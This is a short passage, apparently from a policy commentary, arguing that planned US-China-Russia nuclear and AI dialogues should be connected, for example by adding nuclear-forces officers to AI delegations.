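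The nuclear dialogue that Trump, Xi and Putin promised might bring in those officials, but its mandate does not mention AI, and finance officials lead the American side of the AI dialogue. Unless somebody connects the two dialogues, both could overlook how AI may inform a nuclear decision. Each government could start by adding an officer from its nuclear forces to its AI delegation. The officers would not have to disclose anything at first, but they would know which questions to ask.
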